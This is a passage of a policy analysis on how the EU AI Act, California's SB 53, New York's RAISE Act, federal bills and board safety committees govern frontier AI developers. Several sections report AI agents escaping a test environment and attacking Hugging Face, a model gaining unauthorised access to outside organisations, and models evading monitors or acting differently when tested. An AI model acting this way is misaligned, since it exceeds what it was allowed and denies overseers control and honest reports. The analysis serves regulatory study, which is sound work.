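The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, did postpone the rules for certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and have a model withdrawn from the market (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). It can also fine a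 developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the EU. Mätzler infers that the Office expected companies to have either signed the code or found another way to comply in the areas its three chapters cover.

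Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

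Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The code is clearer about unreleased models, because its signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risk during development as well as after release. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more details, including the number of incidents and how they had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The enforcement made public so far consists of requests for information, not fines or orders to withdraw a model.

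### Little public evidence on quality

The AI Office's dissatisfaction with the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic is some evidence that signing the code does not guarantee good disclosure. But these were voluntary papers about particular incidents, so they are weak evidence about the quality of either company's full safety framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* offers a broader comparison, with criteria that include an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board risk committee, similar to the code's model arrangement. However, the study dates from December 2025, before enforcement began. It also assessed what the frameworks contained, so a company may have had arrangements that it did not describe.

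Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. Signatories give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks and their reports on each model, but they need to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from these.

Even less is public about companies outside the code. A non-signatory does not have to publish its gap analysis, and the Act protects its submissions as confidential. There is apparently no public example of a justification that the Commission has accepted or rejected, from Meta or from xAI on copyright. Under the British system, researchers could read companies' explanations, though hundreds of them were bad.

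### Is the code a mandate in practice?

According to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some basis, since the Commission warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that the Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets fines. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that companies had a choice between the "good guys list" and the "bad guys list".

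The Commission replies that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet duties they already have. It also has reason to ask non-signatories more questions, because it knows less about what they do. Both points are fair. Much of the burden that critics attribute to the code comes from the Act, since a developer that refused to sign would still have to test its models and report serious incidents.

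The pressure to sign comes more from uncertainty about the alternative. Lawyers at William Fry, cited in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, thought the final code left key questions unanswered. A company that signs has a list of measures to follow, while one that refuses has to guess what the Commission will consider adequate and could spend a great deal on its own approach before learning that it guessed wrong. British companies often comply for a similar reason, because investors are less likely to question compliance than a departure.

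This could discourage the innovation that the drafters wanted. The code's introduction welcomes alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. If the Commission published anonymised summaries of the alternatives it had accepted, developers would have less reason to sign merely because signing seemed less risky.

### Is it too loose?

Other critics think the code leaves too much to developers. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed public transparency measures and weakened the risk assessment provisions. The Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), describes the political setting as difficult because the EU's priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and cutting red tape by the time the code appeared.

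Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* objects that this list almost ignores fundamental rights. Signatories must also consider other possible risks, including those to fundamental rights, but each company decides which of these are systemic for its model.

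Martino Lena (2026) makes a more general objection in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Developers decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and she argues that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

She is right about the public but less so about the regulator. Under the code, a signatory must justify its criteria for acceptable risk in its framework, keep track of its key decisions on risk, and show them to the AI Office on request. CSET also considers that the code's safety chapter sets a minimum "far beyond current industry practices".

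Even a good standard is of limited use if nobody can check what developers declare. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaign groups and researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on computing power and test results. This objection is stronger than the complaints about the text, because the AI Office's main advantage over shareholders is its power to investigate whether an explanation is true.

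That takes staff, and when they published the safety chapter, its drafters called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people days before the enforcement powers took effect. The drafters had assumed that the chapter would cover only 5 to 15 developers. With so few, even a small team can study each company far more closely than a fund with shares in hundreds of companies. But the drafters also cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold.

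## American AI laws: publish a safety framework and keep to it

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Each developer sets its own standard, whereas outside experts wrote the EU's code of practice. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which copies much of SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

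### Which developers SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only a "large frontier developer" has to publish a framework, meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

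Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must publish a short report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) names only large developers, so the state apparently cannot fine smaller ones for breaking these rules.

The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

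### What the company writes for itself

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, which the table groups into seven.

| Matter | What the developer must describe | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Outside standards | How it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's best practices | Which standards to use, and how closely to follow them |
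| Dangerous capabilities | The thresholds it uses to identify them, and how it assesses models against them | Where to set the thresholds |
| Safeguards | How it applies them, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house | Which safeguards are adequate |
| Outside assessors | How it uses them to assess risks and safeguards | Whom to hire and what to show them |
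| Security and incidents | How it protects unreleased models from theft and tampering, and how it responds to critical safety incidents | How much protection is enough |
| Internal use | How it manages the risks of using its own models, including models that get around oversight | How much risk to accept |
| Governance and updates | The internal practices that ensure it carries out the framework, and what leads it to revise the framework | Who is responsible, and when to revise |

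SB 53 comes closest to addressing audit committees in its entry on governance. A developer has to describe its governance practices, but it does not need a board committee or an independent director. It could apparently comply by writing that the chief executive approves every release.

SB 53 combines a disclosure rule with a mandate, since a developer must publish a safety framework and then comply with it. The developer cannot explain its non-compliance instead, so in that respect the law is stricter than the British governance code. But the British code sets out what a good company should do, which gives readers a standard to measure a company against. The duty to comply under SB 53 depends on what the developer has promised, so a developer that promises little has little to comply with.

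### Explaining a change instead of a departure

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Suppose a framework promises that an outside firm will test every new model before release. If the developer releases a model without that test, it breaks the law, however good its reasons. But it could apparently rewrite the framework first to make outside tests optional, release the model, and publish the new text with a justification a few weeks later. The report that accompanies each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so a careful reader might notice that the test was skipped. However, the law sets no standard for the justification, and no official has to approve the change.

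This arrangement could still be useful, because a company that weakens a promise has to do so in public, where journalists and rivals will compare the two versions. The law also includes a second, smaller duty to explain. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full document for five years.

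The ban on false statements is stronger than anything in the British system of 1992. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it is carrying out its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A Californian developer that falsely claimed full compliance, as many British companies in the FRC's 2020 sample did, would risk a penalty.

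That penalty is small. It depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the EU's maximum of 3%. Several violations could add up, but a developer with billions in revenue will probably worry more about the publicity than the money.

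### Who checks

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. By contrast, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

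The law's text supports ARI. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. But the law doesn't let the office inspect a developer or order an audit. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and they treat how detailed a framework should be as a question California still has to settle.

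The incident reporting rules have gaps too. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, even though the attack lasted more than two days.

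SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the law, and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. Rule 10A-3 requires a similar channel for complaints about accounting, but puts an independent audit committee in charge of it. SB 53 does not require anyone independent to act on the reports. Even so, the channel gives directors information that does not depend on what the chief executive chooses to tell them, which Toshiba's and Nidec's boards lacked.

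### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and signed them in March 2026. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original text with one that closely follows SB 53, with the same thresholds, ten matters, 30-day justification and ban on false statements. The table shows the main differences.

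| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each matter | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter |
| Critical safety incidents | The developer reports them within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened |
| Summaries of internal risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the regulator accepts |
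| Regulator | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers pay for |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The words "in detail" matter because a developer that has to comply with its own framework has a reason to keep it vague. The New York office can also make rules, and could probably use them to specify how much detail is enough. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts to operate a frontier model in the state, but this requirement, too, gives its board no duties.

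For incident reports only, both laws allow the state to let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Breaking the federal rule then also breaks the state law. Neither law allows this for foreign rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not meet the state reporting requirement.

Both laws have survived so far, although President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In the summer of 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the New York law's starting date. Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

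### How well developers keep their promises

Before any law required it, 16 companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including commitments to test models before release and protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 companies at zero.

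The zeros show that outsiders could not tell whether most of the companies had kept that promise. A company that scored zero may still have had good security, because the study gave credit only for disclosed measures, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that looked for board risk committees, also scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

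The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for frontier AI, which is younger than aviation or nuclear power and has fewer settled methods. But the gap between 35% and 52% is harder to excuse, because closing it would require only practices that at least one developer had already adopted. The study did not examine whether companies followed their frameworks.

Unlike Shrives and Brennan's study of British explanations, neither study checked whether developers had copied one another's wording, so these scores do not show boilerplate in the strict sense. But the most common weaknesses in the frameworks resemble the "general" reasons in British annual reports, because the text is on the right subject but lacks the facts a reader would need to test it. Most frameworks did not put a figure on how much risk the company would accept, or name the capabilities at which it would pause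 development. SB 53 could encourage even vaguer frameworks, because a developer creates a legal duty by writing "we will stop if the model can do X" but can largely avoid one by writing "we will take appropriate measures".

An early accusation under the new law concerned wording of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high", and the Midas Project argued that under the company's framework this rating required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the passage was ambiguous, that only models that could also act autonomously over long periods needed these safeguards, and that it had complied with the law. Whichever reading is right, OpenAI wrote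 the ambiguous rule and was also the first to interpret it. By contrast, an accountant who disagrees with a company's reading of an accounting standard can consult the outside body that wrote the standard.

California's own case against OpenAI is much larger, but the complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, concerns the Hugging Face attack. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models, failed to follow its own internal policies, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. The state may have chosen the older laws because it wants an injunction, and SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a civil penalty.

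The Attorney General also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is accurate, a state official with subpoena power could not get a full account of a known incident. That is a bad sign for SB 53, because the public would find it far harder to learn whether a developer was following its framework.

### OpenAI's safety committee

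One American developer, OpenAI, has a safety committee that it cannot simply abolish. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a social mission as well as profit. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to avoid opposition from those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection with conditions, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

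Under these terms the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and keeps a Safety and Security Committee on its own board. The committee oversees how the business develops and releases models. It can require more safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's framework. On safety questions, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

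OpenAI's committee can stop a product's release, which is a more direct power than an audit committee has, since an audit committee cannot stop the board from publishing the accounts.

The committee's independence is less secure. Its chair, who was the computer scientist Zico Kolter at the time of the agreement, must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the business's board, though he may attend that board's meetings as an observer. The other members may sit on both boards, and almost every director of the Foundation did when the agreement took effect. Rule 10A-3, by contrast, requires every member of an audit committee to pass the same independence tests. A director who sits on both boards shares responsibility for the commercial success of a product that the committee might have to stop, even if that director is not a manager.

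The two attorneys general enforce the terms, and OpenAI has to tell them in advance about significant changes to its governance. Both have far more power than a shareholder reading an explanation. The Californian complaint, which names both the Foundation and the business as defendants, shows that one of them is willing to sue. The complaint also suggests a limit to the committee's best-known power, its veto over releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models in a test environment, so a veto would not have stopped them. The committee could have demanded a more secure environment, but only if it knew the existing one was weak.

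Other states could not easily copy the arrangement. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI was a charity that needed their cooperation. A developer that has always been an ordinary company has no reason to negotiate such terms. Fan and Nguyen's proposal to put a safety committee into state company law would cover those developers too.

### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but by early December 2026 its members had put forward three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

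| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | A licensing regime, with approval before release | Safety standards that the government sets |
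| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first version of the bill in July, with Republican and Democratic sponsors. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, that version would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's recent revision drops this provision, but Obernolte, who led the original with her, is not formally a sponsor of the new bill.

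The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three and is the only one with a sponsor from each party. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

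In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, arguing that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow "even their own commitments". The evidence on frameworks supports that complaint. It is weaker support for detailed federal standards, because the low scores show what developers have failed to write down, not which rules a regulator should impose. The revised FRONTIER Act would let companies choose most of the rules themselves, as SB 53 does, while the SAFE AI Act would take that choice away from them.

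Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement for an independent board committee in any of the three proposals. They compare only the main features, so they could have missed a short clause on governance, but the sponsors have clearly focused on checks from outside the company. Government evaluators do not depend on the developer for their jobs, so they have less need of a committee to protect them. Outside verification organisations might need one if developers can choose and pay them.

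A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so developers will have to decide who chooses those auditors before Congress votes on any of the bills. If the executives who want to release a model also choose its auditor, they will recreate the conflict of interest that audit committees exist to prevent.

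## Which model suits a developer that answers to many governments

Suppose a frontier AI developer called Larkfield is incorporated in Delaware, lists its shares in New York, and sells its models in the EU, Britain and Japan. Its founder holds just over half the votes. It has an audit committee because its listing requires one, but no committee of independent directors oversees the safety of its models. Any of these governments might want it to have such a safety committee, but not all of them have the legal power to require it.

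### Which rules reach the board

American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, including who sits on its board and what the directors owe to shareholders. Delaware law therefore governs Larkfield's board wherever the company sells its models. Federal securities law adds the requirement to have an audit committee, while most other rules apply to the company because of its models.

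| Rule | What it reaches | Force | Independent safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware company law | The board | Compulsory | Not required |
| Rule 10A-3 and exchange rules | The board | Compulsory | Not required; they cover the audit committee |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | Larkfield as a developer | Compulsory, but Larkfield writes its own safety framework | Not required |
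| EU AI Act | Models sold in the EU | Compulsory | Not required |
| EU code of practice | The same models, and how Larkfield oversees their risks | Voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that its own measures satisfy the Act | Suggested, with no test of independence |
| British law | Products and services sold in Britain | Compulsory, but with no dedicated frontier AI law | Not required |
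| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Business in Japan | A duty to cooperate, without fines | Not required |
| Hiroshima Process reporting | The whole company | Voluntary | Not required |

The European, British and Japanese rules on audit committees do not apply to Larkfield, because it was formed and listed elsewhere. A subsidiary in Tokyo would fall under Japanese company law, but its directors could not stop the parent from releasing a model. Neither of the two sets of rules that bind Larkfield's board directly covers AI safety, and the AI safety rules place few requirements on the board.

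Japan has the lightest AI law of the three foreign markets. Its AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, requires companies that develop or supply AI to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance, but it cannot fine them under the Act.

The Hiroshima Process began under Japan's presidency of the G7, which agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they apply the code. The OECD does not grade the answers, and some give little detail. In response to a question about how it classified and evaluated risks, Anthropic (2025) referred readers to its online Transparency Hub. A common questionnaire is meant to let readers compare companies without searching each one's website, and this response does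 not allow that, though the Hub may contain a good answer. In the Hub, Anthropic (2025) reports "considerable overlap" between the core requirements of the voluntary frameworks it follows. If that is right, one well-designed committee could serve several governments.

The British government has struggled to agree how far its AI rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including access to models, the power to stop a model, and safeguards for irreversible releases.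 None of the ten headings concerns a developer's board.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want an international agreement first, and hope to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to get one. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). This does not flatly contradict the October clause, since a power to test some models does not require the government to test them all, but the clause and an international agreement cannot both be the main plan.

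### What Anthropic's listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)). The company must now follow Rule 10A-3, whose timetable for new listings requires most of its audit committee to be independent by about mid-February 2027, and all of it by November. Dario and Daniela Amodei cannot be members because they are executives.

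Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the developer as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. A controlled company does not need to have a majority of independent directors or to have independent committees for pay and nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee.

That committee can help an employee who thinks Anthropic has overstated its revenue, but an employee who thinks a model is evading its monitors has to rely on SB 53's reporting channel, because Rule 10A-3 doesn't cover that complaint. Securities rules also don't determine who chooses the people who test the models.

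Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which "helps oversee" the safety and security of models (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). But under the company's safety framework, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final judgement on whether a model's risk assessment and the resulting plan are adequate. The company needs approval from both the board and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much the same risk anyway.

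Kevin Frazier, a law professor in Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such questions (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Sharma's reading of the framework provides an answer, but Anthropic writes the framework and can change it. OpenAI's framework also leaves the initial decision to the chief executive or a delegate, but its safety committee can halt the release.

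The listing has done more for disclosure. The terms of the trust were still private on 7 October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic filed them with the SEC less than three weeks later, and Sharma could then point out that outside shareholders need to have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year to enforce the trust agreement. Few investors will ever meet that test, but a false account of these arrangements could now break securities law, which was not a serious concern when Anthropic was a private company describing itself on its website.

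### Four ways to require a safety committee

A country could make the committee a condition of selling frontier models there. This market-access mandate would work without action by Delaware or Congress. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the same kind of pressure on foreign companies listed in New York.

A comply-or-explain code would be cheaper and much easier for countries to agree on. The OECD could add a question about safety committees to the Hiroshima Process questionnaire, and a single explanation from Larkfield would then serve every country. A code also lets a company keep an unusual structure that works well.

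Britain's arrangement for audit committees suggests combining a legal minimum with a comply-or-explain code for the details. The law might require an independent committee with the power to stop a release, while the code would recommend its size, expertise and methods. Larkfield could then depart from those recommendations if it explained why, but it would still have to have the committee.

The last option is a home-country mandate that other countries recognise. American law would require Larkfield to have a single committee, which the EU, Britain and Japan would accept instead of applying any committee rule of their own, if it met published conditions like those the SEC set for boards of kansayaku.

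### Conflicting demands and the threat to leave

Suppose the EU required an employee representative on the safety committee, as German law does on supervisory boards, and Japan barred anyone on the company's payroll. If both rules were conditions of market access, Larkfield could not satisfy them with one committee. Under a comply-or-explain code, it could follow one rule and explain why it had departed from the other. A short legal minimum would cause fewer such conflicts, and recognition, in which one government accepts compliance with another's rules, is meant to deal with those that remain.

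However, recognition cannot settle a dispute over what the committee decides. One government may want a model that another thinks is dangerous, and the pressure may come from the developer's home government. *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic’s IPO puts AI accountability to the test* (Gadinis, 2026) mentions that Anthropic clashed with the American government to keep its ban on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A European regulator that relied entirely on an American one would be badly placed in a dispute like that. It should accept the American committee but keep its own power over products.

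Reynolds's fear of losing access to new models is mainly an argument against market-access mandates. It is more convincing against compulsory testing, which could delay every release, than against a safety committee, which would cost Larkfield very little compared with its British revenue. The founder might still object to the committee's power, because a committee that could stop a release in Britain could probably stop it everywhere. Britain might be a small enough market to give up. The EU is in a stronger position, and has already imposed much more expensive duties on developers.

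Withdrawal would not protect British people either, because a criminal could use a Larkfield model sold only in America to attack a British hospital. A home-country mandate avoids this problem because it still binds a company that leaves a foreign market. But a company can also change its home jurisdiction. Tesla reincorporated from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Larkfield could do the same if Delaware alone adopted the state-law safety committee that Fan and Nguyen propose, though a federal rule would be harder to escape.

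### Owners who control the vote

Comply or explain relies on shareholders, but at Larkfield the founder can outvote all the other shareholders. Anthropic's public shareholders are in a similar position because its seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. According to the filing he quotes, ordinary shareholders generally cannot affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Having more than one class of share is common among newly listed technology companies, including 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025.

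A legal requirement does not depend on shareholders' votes, but it needs a definition of independence that fits these companies. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and elect four of its seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to give directors the right incentives when their decisions will have consequences far beyond the company. The founders cannot remove those four directors by voting their special share, which is a stronger safeguard than most listed companies have.

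There are two reasons to doubt the independence of Anthropic's trust. The founders helped to choose the first trustees, as Frazier points out, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. An independence rule that covered only fees and family ties would miss both problems. It should also cover who can appoint and remove a committee member, which the SEC considered in 2003 when it refused to recognise a board of auditors elected by management.

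### Practice that changes faster than rules

The basic job of a company audit committee has changed slowly over decades, but methods for testing frontier models can become obsolete within a year. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper by Jonas Schuett and four co-authors, addresses this problem. A specific rule, such as an order to test for named capabilities by a set protocol, gives companies certainty and is easy to enforce, but it goes out of date quickly and encourages box-ticking. A broad principle lasts longer but is harder to enforce, because somebody has to judge each company's interpretation.

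They recommend starting with compulsory principles, with regulators closely watching how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. This is much stricter than comply or explain, because a developer could not decline a principle. It resembles the British duty to apply the Code's principles and explain how, except that a regulator would read the explanation instead of shareholders.

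The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. It is reasonable to think developers are best placed to invent tests, but that is no reason to let them decide whether they have passed. Gadinis makes a similar distinction, crediting Anthropic with writing its own rules early and applying them openly, though he thinks its weak point is monitoring. Anthropic says that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

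Lawmakers could also use rules for some parts of a safety committee's work and principles for others. They could set rules now on who may sit on the committee, who pays its advisers and whether it can meet evaluators without executives, because these questions do not depend on the state of AI research. The choice of tests the committee should demand is better left to a principle or a code, because a mandate that fixed the tests would soon be out of date. This favours a legal minimum that has developers explain how they handle the details, whether the home country or a foreign market imposes it.

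### Harm to people who own no shares

Larkfield's shareholders have some reason to care about a disaster, since it could ruin the company. But they can lose no more than their investment, while other people could lose much more. In a July 2026 judgment that Gadinis quotes, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of an ordinary company must act with "the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". If Larkfield is an ordinary company, a safety committee that wanted to delay a profitable release would have to argue that the delay would eventually benefit shareholders. A legal duty would make that argument unnecessary, because directors may not break the law to increase profits.

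Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of other people affected by what it does. This allows them to accept lower profits but does not determine when they should. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway in how it measures the benefit.

Timing matters even more than duties. A company can correct false accounts, but it cannot recall a model once anyone can download its weights. An explanation in next year's annual report would not help people the model had already harmed. Sharma wants boards to specify who can override a pause, and to record that person's name and reasons before the release. He doesn't want a chief executive to "proceed first and explain later", which is how comply or explain normally works. His proposal is for boards and investors, but a code or a law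 could include it too.

A rule tied to sales also may not apply to a model that Larkfield uses only internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models used this way. A home-country mandate could cover internal use as well as releases. A foreign government could try to do the same, and signatories to the EU code already accept such coverage for models in development, but a foreign government would find breaches harder to detect.

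### Two explanations from Larkfield

Suppose an international code recommends a safety committee of at least three independent directors, and Larkfield has none. It could write:

> The Board is committed to developing AI safely and responsibly. It considers oversight of safety by the whole Board appropriate to the Company's circumstances and in the interests of its stakeholders. The Board keeps its governance arrangements under review.

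Or it could write:

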